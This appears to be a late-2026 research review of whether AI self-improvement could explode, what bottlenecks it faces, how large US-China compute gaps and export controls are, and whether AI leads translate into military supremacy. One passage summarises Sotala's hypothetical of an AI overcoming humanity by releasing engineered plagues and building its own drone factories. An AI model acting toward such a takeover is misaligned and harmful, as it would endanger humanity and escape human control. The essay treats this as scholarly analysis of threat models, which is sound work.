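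That case seems unusual only if the model treats feedback as continuous. In practice, someone has to design an improvement, test it and build it into a new system before that system can contribute to the next round. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still outpace every exponential, but it cannot reach infinity by any date unless the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero.

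The amount gained per cycle hardly matters to this result. In one of Ord's examples, the nth cycle takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by the huge factor 2^A, yet A stays finite at every date. If the nth cycle takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, A reaches infinity on a fixed date, even though that cycle adds only 1/n to A.

A 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how a minimum time for each hardware generation limits acceleration. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings finish within four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, because a factory needs that long to make new chips, the acceleration stops after the fourth doubling. Speed then grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year.

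Ord thinks some such minimum is very likely. Developing the next generation of chipmaking machines takes decades, and redesigning a model's main training run takes months. An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite the program that manages its prompts and tools, but this improves only a small part of the system, so he expects the gains to run out unless other parts improve too. He sketches an explosion in which growth accelerates as AI shortens the cycle, settles at a much faster exponential rate, and finally levels off as AI approaches some ceiling.

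This makes a mathematical singularity less plausible, but Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speedup would bring many of the same dangers.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a separate model based on a reproduction number, like the one used to study epidemics. The number is the research productivity that an improvement feeds back into the next system, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If it is above 1, an improvement leads to larger improvements in later cycles, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. With a number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, however many chips and researchers a company adds. To go faster, the company has to shorten the cycle or raise the number.

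Burtsev's model also separates speed from self-amplification. A company that spends ten times as much may progress very quickly with a reproduction number below 1, while another may pass 1 without any visible change in its progress. The number can fall below 1 again as the remaining ideas get harder. When laboratories learn from one another, the industry can amplify its own progress even if no single laboratory could.

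Both authors conclude that a steepening curve on a benchmark is weak evidence. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This pattern would not lead to growth towards infinity if it continued, though many readers would take it for the start of such growth. He recommends that governments consider requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would show how much room for acceleration remains.

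### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who expect machines to improve themselves quickly to far beyond human intelligence rely on implausible assumptions about growth. He says that good ideas get harder to find, that some step in the research process will become a bottleneck, and that machines face physical limits. He adds that in fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. Thorstad thinks a claim of sustained, accelerating growth is so unusual that its defenders need much stronger evidence than they have offered.

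The Jones-type models already include the difficulty of finding ideas, as the parameter β, and growth in them can still accelerate if λ is larger than β. Whether it is larger has to be measured, so Thorstad's point about the burden of proof still applies. Physical limits guarantee that growth stops eventually, but Ord notes that a ceiling many orders of magnitude above the starting point would leave room for a very large explosion. Ord also lists ceilings that might be much lower, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data.

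The chess comparison depends on the scale. A chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent. A program whose rating rises by the same amount each year is improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of winning. Ord concludes that "linear" and "exponential" often describe the choice of scale more than the progress itself. Optimists could also make a modest trend look explosive by choosing a convenient measure. For instance, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake goes to infinity as its success rate approaches 100%, but this means only that the system has become reliable at those tasks.

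Thorstad's remaining objection is that something other than researchers will run short. This objection is harder to answer, and most recent research on the subject is about it.

### What could run short

AI laboratories need compute for experiments as well as for running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments, broadly defined. If AI produced ten times as many ideas but a laboratory could test no more of them than before, progress might barely speed up.

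How much limited compute would slow AI research depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this from how laboratories' mix of staff and compute responded when the relative prices of the two changed. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. With no substitution, a fixed stock of chips would cap the speed of research no matter how many AI researchers a company had. With easy substitution, AI labour could replace most of the missing chips. The later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describes these findings as inconclusive.

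Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories measure how much research progress depends on labour and compute by giving teams random amounts of each and comparing their results. Since that would be expensive, they propose asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Training compute may be a bottleneck too. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues review, estimated that algorithmic progress had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. Some improvements therefore help mainly at large scale. This is a problem for the standard model, which assumes that algorithms can improve rapidly while compute stays fixed. Laboratories also need data centres to house more chips, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American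 projects in the first three months of 2026.

Researchers disagree about the role of data in algorithmic progress. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most so-called algorithmic progress is really better data, such as cleaner web text or more realistic practice tasks. Filtering web text is largely a one-time gain, but AI could help produce many more practice tasks. One study instead found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage of data would matter less.

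A real acceleration may still stop early, because AI helps with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would fall by only half. Some steps are also near their natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which rapid progress on the steps AI handles well is followed by a slowdown while the other steps catch up.

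They also think AI may speed up progress in narrow skills before broad ones. A computer can check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI can practise such tasks by itself. Judgement about which research direction to pursue is much harder to score. AI might therefore improve explosively at coding and mathematics but slowly at messier work. A coalition that led in such an explosion would have a large advantage in some fields and little in others. A system highly skilled at narrow research might also discover a better way for AI to learn, and progress would then broaden.

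### Efficiency and capability

Standard models count research labour in a single unit, so enough weak researchers always add up to a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore tracks improvements in both capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much of that work AI does per unit of compute.

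If AI becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do but learns no new ones, the speed of research is eventually limited by how fast people finish the rest. Tadepalli derives a formula for the most research a laboratory could do with unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. The result depends on how far strength in one task can make up for weakness in another. If AI can do half the tasks and no such compensation is possible, unlimited AI labour only doubles research, because the human staff can concentrate on the other half. At the degree of compensation Tadepalli considers most likely, research rises about sixfold. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, research rises tenfold without compensation and more than 350-fold at the most likely value.

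If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, it can attempt more tasks, but the same chips must cover all of them, so each task gets less computing power. Efficiency gains let the same chips run more AI researchers, much as population growth increased the number of human researchers. Tadepalli shows that, without growth in compute or human staff, acceleration can sustain itself only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Faster improvement in one cannot make up for slow improvement in the other.

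He expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. He estimates that AI needed about 2.5 times less compute each year for the same results, while research staff at the leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Dividing the logarithms of those growth factors gives 1.07, so efficiency barely meets the condition. Other researchers' central estimates of similar ratios range from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. Eth and Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4.

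Tadepalli uses time horizons to measure capability because he has no list of AI research tasks to measure it from. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes a little under half of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more compute. He estimates the capability return at 3.45, well above 1.

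Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are too poor to support such an estimate. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. In his model, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning everything else combined.

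His capability estimate depends on some strong simplifications. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and that METR's software tasks resemble AI research. He also leaves out compute for experiments, which was Whitfill and Wu's concern, and this omission makes an acceleration look easier than it may be. On the other hand, in his model people always do some of the tasks, so it cannot describe fully automated research, and he treats AI with better research judgement than any human as just a more efficient worker.

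### Is the loop strong enough now?

Tadepalli asks whether past trends are fast enough to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI improves, which bears more directly on whether a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They find that a self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point to raise research productivity by about 15%.

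The 15% figure comes from tracing one improvement around the loop. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, while research staff and compute for experiments have also roughly tripled. So tripling efficiency again takes about three times the research effort. Across past models, tripling the effective compute has raised the index by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort in turn, which requires a little over 15% growth per point, compounded.

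To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues started from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, and one found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported getting about four times as much done with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

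Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, since it relies on people's impressions of their own productivity. Making an engineer four times as fast also doesn't make the whole laboratory four times as fast, because experiments still take time and compute. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers' estimates of their own productivity gain ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, those estimates would give only 2% to 4% a point. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore looks fairly safe as far as uplift is concerned.

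The 15% threshold is much less certain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but published estimates for language models range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. All else equal, the threshold would fall to about 7% at 10 times a year, below the 9% estimate, and rise to about 40% at 1.5 times. Research effort may also have grown faster than the threefold rate the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If the extra effort has produced only the same rate of progress, the returns to research are lower than assumed and the threshold is higher.

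Both the 15% and the 9% are therefore rough, and the 9% is also an average over a period in which AI's usefulness to researchers changed quickly. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest models could therefore be close to the threshold even though the average is below it, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

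### What the laboratories report

Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that its average engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared Claude with its own researchers on decisions about what to do next in a research project. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This comparison is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than the volume of code, because choosing what to try is the research skill that people most often say AI lacks.

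Anthropic has also tried to measure automation directly. In *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (2026), Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright divided the company's research and development on its models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli notes that the company published only overall shares, without the list of tasks or the rating of each. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the work AI has taken over is routine or includes the tasks that limit progress.

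A deeper problem is that the figures measure activity. Eight times as much code doesn't necessarily mean eight times as many discoveries, particularly if AI makes long programs easy to write. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows that the company finds AI coding worth paying for, but it measures an input to research rather than the results. Each company also chooses its own statistics, so nobody can compare them, and companies that sell AI benefit if people believe their products do the work of top researchers.

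AI has performed unevenly in tests on research tasks. The laboratories report that models beat people at optimisation problems when the people are given 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complicated debugging. In one study, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. Another study followed AI through whole research projects and found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. These results fit the expectation that AI will first speed up the parts of research that can be checked.

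Companies could resolve much of the uncertainty without giving away trade secrets. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies publish almost no data on how much they spend on running AI systems as researchers, although that figure is central to the question.

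### What forecasters expect

In August 2025, METR published a small survey on whether AI progress would accelerate sharply. The typical expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The typical superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave an 8% chance.

People at the laboratories expect more. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. This is a forecast of automation, and it could come true without an intelligence explosion. In Ord's equation, β could still be larger than λ even if AI did all the research.

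People who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. Experts also underestimated it, as did Todd, who includes his own forecasts in the comparison. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. These results are a reason to treat METR's 8% as low. But the forecasts were about AI capabilities in general, which can improve faster than expected because companies spend more on them, even without a feedback loop.

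Forecasts have also moved both later and earlier within a year. In December 2025, the *AI 2027* group pushed its model's date for superintelligence back to 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported. By the autumn of 2026, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, was saying that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. According to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, he thought AI was already superintelligent at mathematics in many ways but still fell short in aspects of common sense. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on the military news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027.

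## Whether the leader's margin over its rivals grows or shrinks

If AI research accelerates, it may accelerate in every country that has good models and enough chips. A coalition pulls ahead only if its rivals speed up less than it does, or if growth becomes so fast that being a few months behind means having far weaker AI. Rivals can also steal, copy or rediscover whatever the leader finds.

### What a six-month lead is worth

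If two sides follow the same exponential growth curve six months apart, and neither copies the other, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant.

The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises if growth is hyperbolic, the kind that would reach infinity on a fixed date. In the simplest case (r = 2 in Ord's equation), capability A is proportional to 1/(t* − t), where t is the present date and t* is the date on which the leader's curve reaches infinity. When the leader is m months from that date, a follower six months behind is m + 6 months from its own, so the leader is (m + 6)/m times as capable.

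| Months before the leader reaches t* | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 13 |

The follower is six months behind in every row. Ord counts this widening gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. He doubts that growth would stay hyperbolic for long, but the ratio rises as long as the growth rate does. If the rate later settles at a higher level, the ratio levels off. If AI instead reaches a ceiling, the follower arrives there six months later, so the leader has only a short time to use its advantage.

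In practice, the capability curves of the leader and a rival would differ. A rival with fewer chips would improve more slowly and fall further behind, both in months and in capability, but one that stole the leader's model would catch up immediately.

### Decisive leads without a sudden takeoff

Some authors think a lead could be decisive even if AI improves fairly gradually. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) argues that a small edge in one crucial field might be enough for an AI to overcome humanity's defences if attack is easier than defence in that field. In Sotala's example, an AI is better at designing plagues than people are at stopping them, and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases the plagues, then builds its own infrastructure with drone factories it has bought legally.

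Sotala's argument concerns an AI that acts for itself, and it is weaker for a coalition of states. He notes that countries avoid engineered plagues because the disease could spread back to their own people. He also argues that an attacker who wants to spare lives may need more sophisticated abilities. A coalition that wanted to protect its citizens and trading partners would therefore probably need a larger lead than the AI he describes.

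Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead of between four months and three years in technology generally could be decisive. The rest of the world together will find more ideas than any one project, so he had to explain how a single project could get so far ahead.

Kokotajlo argued that a leading project could stay ahead through secrecy. In his model, each project can use all the public ideas plus the ones it has kept to itself, so the project with the most secrets is ahead of every other project, even if it finds fewer ideas than all of them combined. He expected the leading companies to stop publishing, and he did not expect spying to speed up as much as research. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive advantage.

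Rivals could respond by pooling their research and shutting the leader out. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends heavily on a few gifted people talking face to face. He added that a successful pool would amount to one large project, which could itself gain a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo later found that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, the leader needs ten times as many secrets to stay three years ahead. He compared the two projects to cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. Similarly, if a leader gets most of its progress from public research, its lead in time shrinks as that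 research speeds up. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead.

### How rivals catch up

Stealing the model weights is the fastest way to catch up, but the thief can run only as many copies as its own chips allow. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees. The United States had roughly ten times China's compute, so it could put about ten times as many of them to work, in AI research as well as in business. The weights also don't include the methods and data needed to train the next model.

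A rival can distill a model without breaking into its developer's systems. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who said the laboratories do this to avoid building their own data pipelines. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so a company can protect its best model by keeping it in-house, but it then loses the revenue from selling access. Governments can also restrict access. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the Trump administration limited foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026.

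Open-weight releases help both sides, because American companies can study the models that Chinese laboratories often publish, and Chinese companies can learn from whatever Americans publish. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves.

Chinese companies also get access to American chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This was legal when Anthropic wrote in May 2026, because American law controlled the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

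Finally, rivals can find the same ideas independently. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithmic innovation and electricity generation. If he is right, many American discoveries will not stay exclusive for long, however well the laboratories guard them.

An intelligence explosion would make the slower ways of catching up less useful. Copying a model's weights takes hours, but distillation requires at least some training, and smuggling and installing chips can take months. At the speed research reaches in *AI 2027* by August 2027, each month of delay puts the follower about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress further behind. Theft would still work at that pace, and rediscovery might too if the follower had automated its own research.

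### How far apart the models are

In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead at at least several months, though it calls estimates of this kind "necessarily uncertain". The size of the gap depends partly on which models one compares. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so a comparison of publicly available models would have left it out and made the American lead look smaller. As Chinese laboratories keep more of their best models private, public comparisons will understate their progress too. The choice of test also matters, because a distilled model may do as well as the original on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. It is also hard to convert a difference in scores into months, because the same difference represents fewer months when progress speeds up.

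### How large the compute gap is

Anthropic's *2028* paper bases much of its argument about compute on two figures. It projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

The 4% matches McGuire's result for a case that deliberately favours Huawei. He multiplied the speed of each company's planned chips by the number it might make, and assumed that Huawei would make two million in 2026. In his median case, Huawei makes one million, and their total computing power is under 3% of that of Nvidia's chips. A former congressman writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year. That pace is close to McGuire's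 median case, so 4% is probably too high. The comparison also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and those of other Chinese firms.

Anthropic attributes the 11-fold figure only to "one study". The figure compares the compute each country can use, which may include imported, smuggled and rented chips. A gap in usable compute will normally be smaller than a gap in what each country's companies produce.

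Other estimates vary for similar reasons. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated a 21- to 49-fold American advantage in AI compute produced in 2026, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. The range depends on the numerical precision used to rate Nvidia's newest chips, which run faster at lower precision. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites another Institute for Progress estimate that American production equals 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei's equals 62,000 to 160,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives the lowest estimate, which counts chips already in use. It estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced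 AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, and expected little change through 2027.

| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Advanced AI chips in each country, 2024 | 5-fold |
| RAND | Compute capacity, 2025 | About 10-fold |
| Study cited by Anthropic | Compute each side could use under tighter controls | About 11-fold |
| Institute for Progress | Compute produced in 2026, without exports or smuggling | 21- to 49-fold |
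| McGuire, high case | Nvidia's and Huawei's output, 2026 | 25-fold |
| Feith | American and Huawei output, 2026 | 43- to 111-fold |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia's and Huawei's output through 2028, with only Chinese memory for Huawei | About 100-fold |

National totals can also be misleading, because American compute is divided among competing companies. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain alone has only twice China's compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network that China launched in 2022 to pool computing power, much like an electricity grid. But China has less money to spend. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

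### Whether a compute lead compounds

Anthropic claims that an advantage in compute becomes an advantage in algorithms, and then a durable lead in AI. The size of that lead depends on whether the leader can keep its algorithms secret. According to McGuire, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a rival with an eleventh of the leader's compute has about what the leader had 20 months earlier. If its algorithms are also 20 months behind, so are its models.

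The rival's lag is shorter if it learns every algorithm as soon as the leader finds it. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, compute and algorithms together improve the leader's training runs by a factor of 12.6 a year (4.2 times 3). The 11-fold gap in compute then puts the rival about 11 months behind. For a fivefold gap, the lag falls from about 13 months to eight. These figures assume that both sides put the same share of their compute into their largest training run. A rival that put in a larger share could be closer behind.

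Full automation of AI research would make secrecy matter far more. In Jones's equation, with λ at 0.6, a leader with 11 times as many chips to run AI researchers would improve its algorithms about four times as fast as a rival starting from the same point. A year's work for the leader would take the rival more than four years, so the lead would grow in months as well as in capability. But if every discovery leaked immediately, the leader would keep only its 11-fold advantage in compute. If algorithms were improving ten times as fast as they do now, that advantage would amount to a lead of only about two months.

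So far, a large advantage in compute has produced a modest lead in models. Anthropic blames smuggling and distillation. The calculation suggests that the lead is also modest because much algorithmic knowledge still spreads quickly between the two countries. Compounding may also have barely begun, because people still make many of the decisions about what to research. These explanations are compatible, and we cannot tell from the size of the present gap which matters most.

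### Export controls at the end of 2026

In October 2022, the United States banned the sale to China of AI chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100. President Trump loosened the ban in December 2025 by allowing sales of the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the plan included a 25% fee for the American government. In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped refusing license applications by default and began reviewing them case by case.

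McGuire warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were far smaller. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. By May, Nvidia had delivered no H200s under these approvals, and in July an official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

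In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict Chinese firms' use of rented chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese firms access to substantial computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts serving such customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence, with an exception for American companies.

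The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. The department had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress.

The same rule removed an export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That control was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. Because it governed exports, it would have done little to stop spies from stealing the weights.

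Political pressure for tighter controls grew the same month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) discusses Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company facing allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China.

Congress is considering three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would give lawmakers more control over chip exports, the Chip Security Act would require location tracking on some chips, and the Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment and press allies to adopt similar ones. On 3 December, the head of an advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of them passing as high as 65%, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The odds then improved when the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed agreed that day to include all three in the annual defence bill, as Eastland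 reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

### Do controls slow China or make it self-sufficient?

Opponents argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. One of them, a former congressman writing in Townhall, voted in 1998 to treat communications satellites as munitions for export purposes. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and he fears the same will happen with chips. He points out that Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 were up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

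Huawei is selling more chips, but those shipments do not show that China can make them without foreign help. McGuire notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. It is therefore unclear how many of the chips Huawei produced in 2025 came from Chinese factories.

Epoch AI's projections show how China could narrow its memory gap and still be far behind in compute. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei would have from Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI expects this gap to fall to 11-fold by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, the 2028 gaps come to about 100-fold, so Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. Smuggling in ten times as much memory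 as China makes would raise that to about 11%.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the speed advantage of the best Western chips over the best Chinese ones had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. McGuire, using a different measure, puts the Western lead at fivefold in 2025 and expects it to grow to 17-fold by late 2027. His forecast relies on published product plans and on his view that controls on chipmaking equipment are holding Chinese factories to an older manufacturing process.

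Selling China more American chips would not necessarily weaken Huawei. The Institute for Progress argues that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand even at peak production, so imports would add to China's compute instead of replacing domestic chips. Beijing could also guarantee customers for Huawei by requiring Chinese buyers to choose local products. Anthropic adds that China's large state chip programmes began years before the American controls.

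The evidence therefore suggests that export controls will reduce China's compute for at least the next few years, even if they also give Chinese firms more reason to buy from Huawei. Whether that helps the United States in the long run depends on when AI takes over AI research. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese memory production to let Huawei catch up with Nvidia by 2030. If automation comes around 2028, as several of the scenarios assume, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s will be too late to affect the early lead. If automation takes another decade or more, China may no longer need American chips by then.

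## Whether superior AI would bring military supremacy

A coalition with far better AI than its rivals would still have to turn it into military power, and how much power it needs depends on whom it faces. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Invading one of them would be extremely dangerous if it could still destroy several of the invader's cities after losing on the battlefield, however good the invader's drones were. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries in other ways but leave their nuclear deterrents intact. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrents too, and only this would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

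### The case for a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring the equivalent of a strategic monopoly, and argues in Situational Awareness that this would not require godlike inventions. The leader could use better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, send millions of mouse-sized drones into a country to sabotage its nuclear forces, and use robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. New science might also produce unforeseen methods, perhaps including a way to switch off nuclear weapons from a distance. Having many possible routes strengthens his case because a defender has to block all of them.

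Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the AI executive Alexandr Wang. Their list of possible superweapons overlaps with Aschenbrenner's, but also includes a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure and a "fog of war machine" that uses elaborate deceptions to hide an attacker's intentions. They say that superintelligence would speed up all later military invention, and that a country that alone possessed it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Technology was only part of that conquest, though, since the Spanish also had many thousands of local allies and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population.

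Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate subcommittee about a similar danger in March 2025, drawing on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) calls it the problem of "wonder weapons", inventions that suddenly give their first owner a decisive advantage. Mitre asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. His example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would exploit so many weaknesses at once that the victim could not strike back through cyberspace. Even this would not necessarily give the attacker a strategic monopoly, because the victim might still have its nuclear weapons.

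### Why nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle

James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive. His chapter, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

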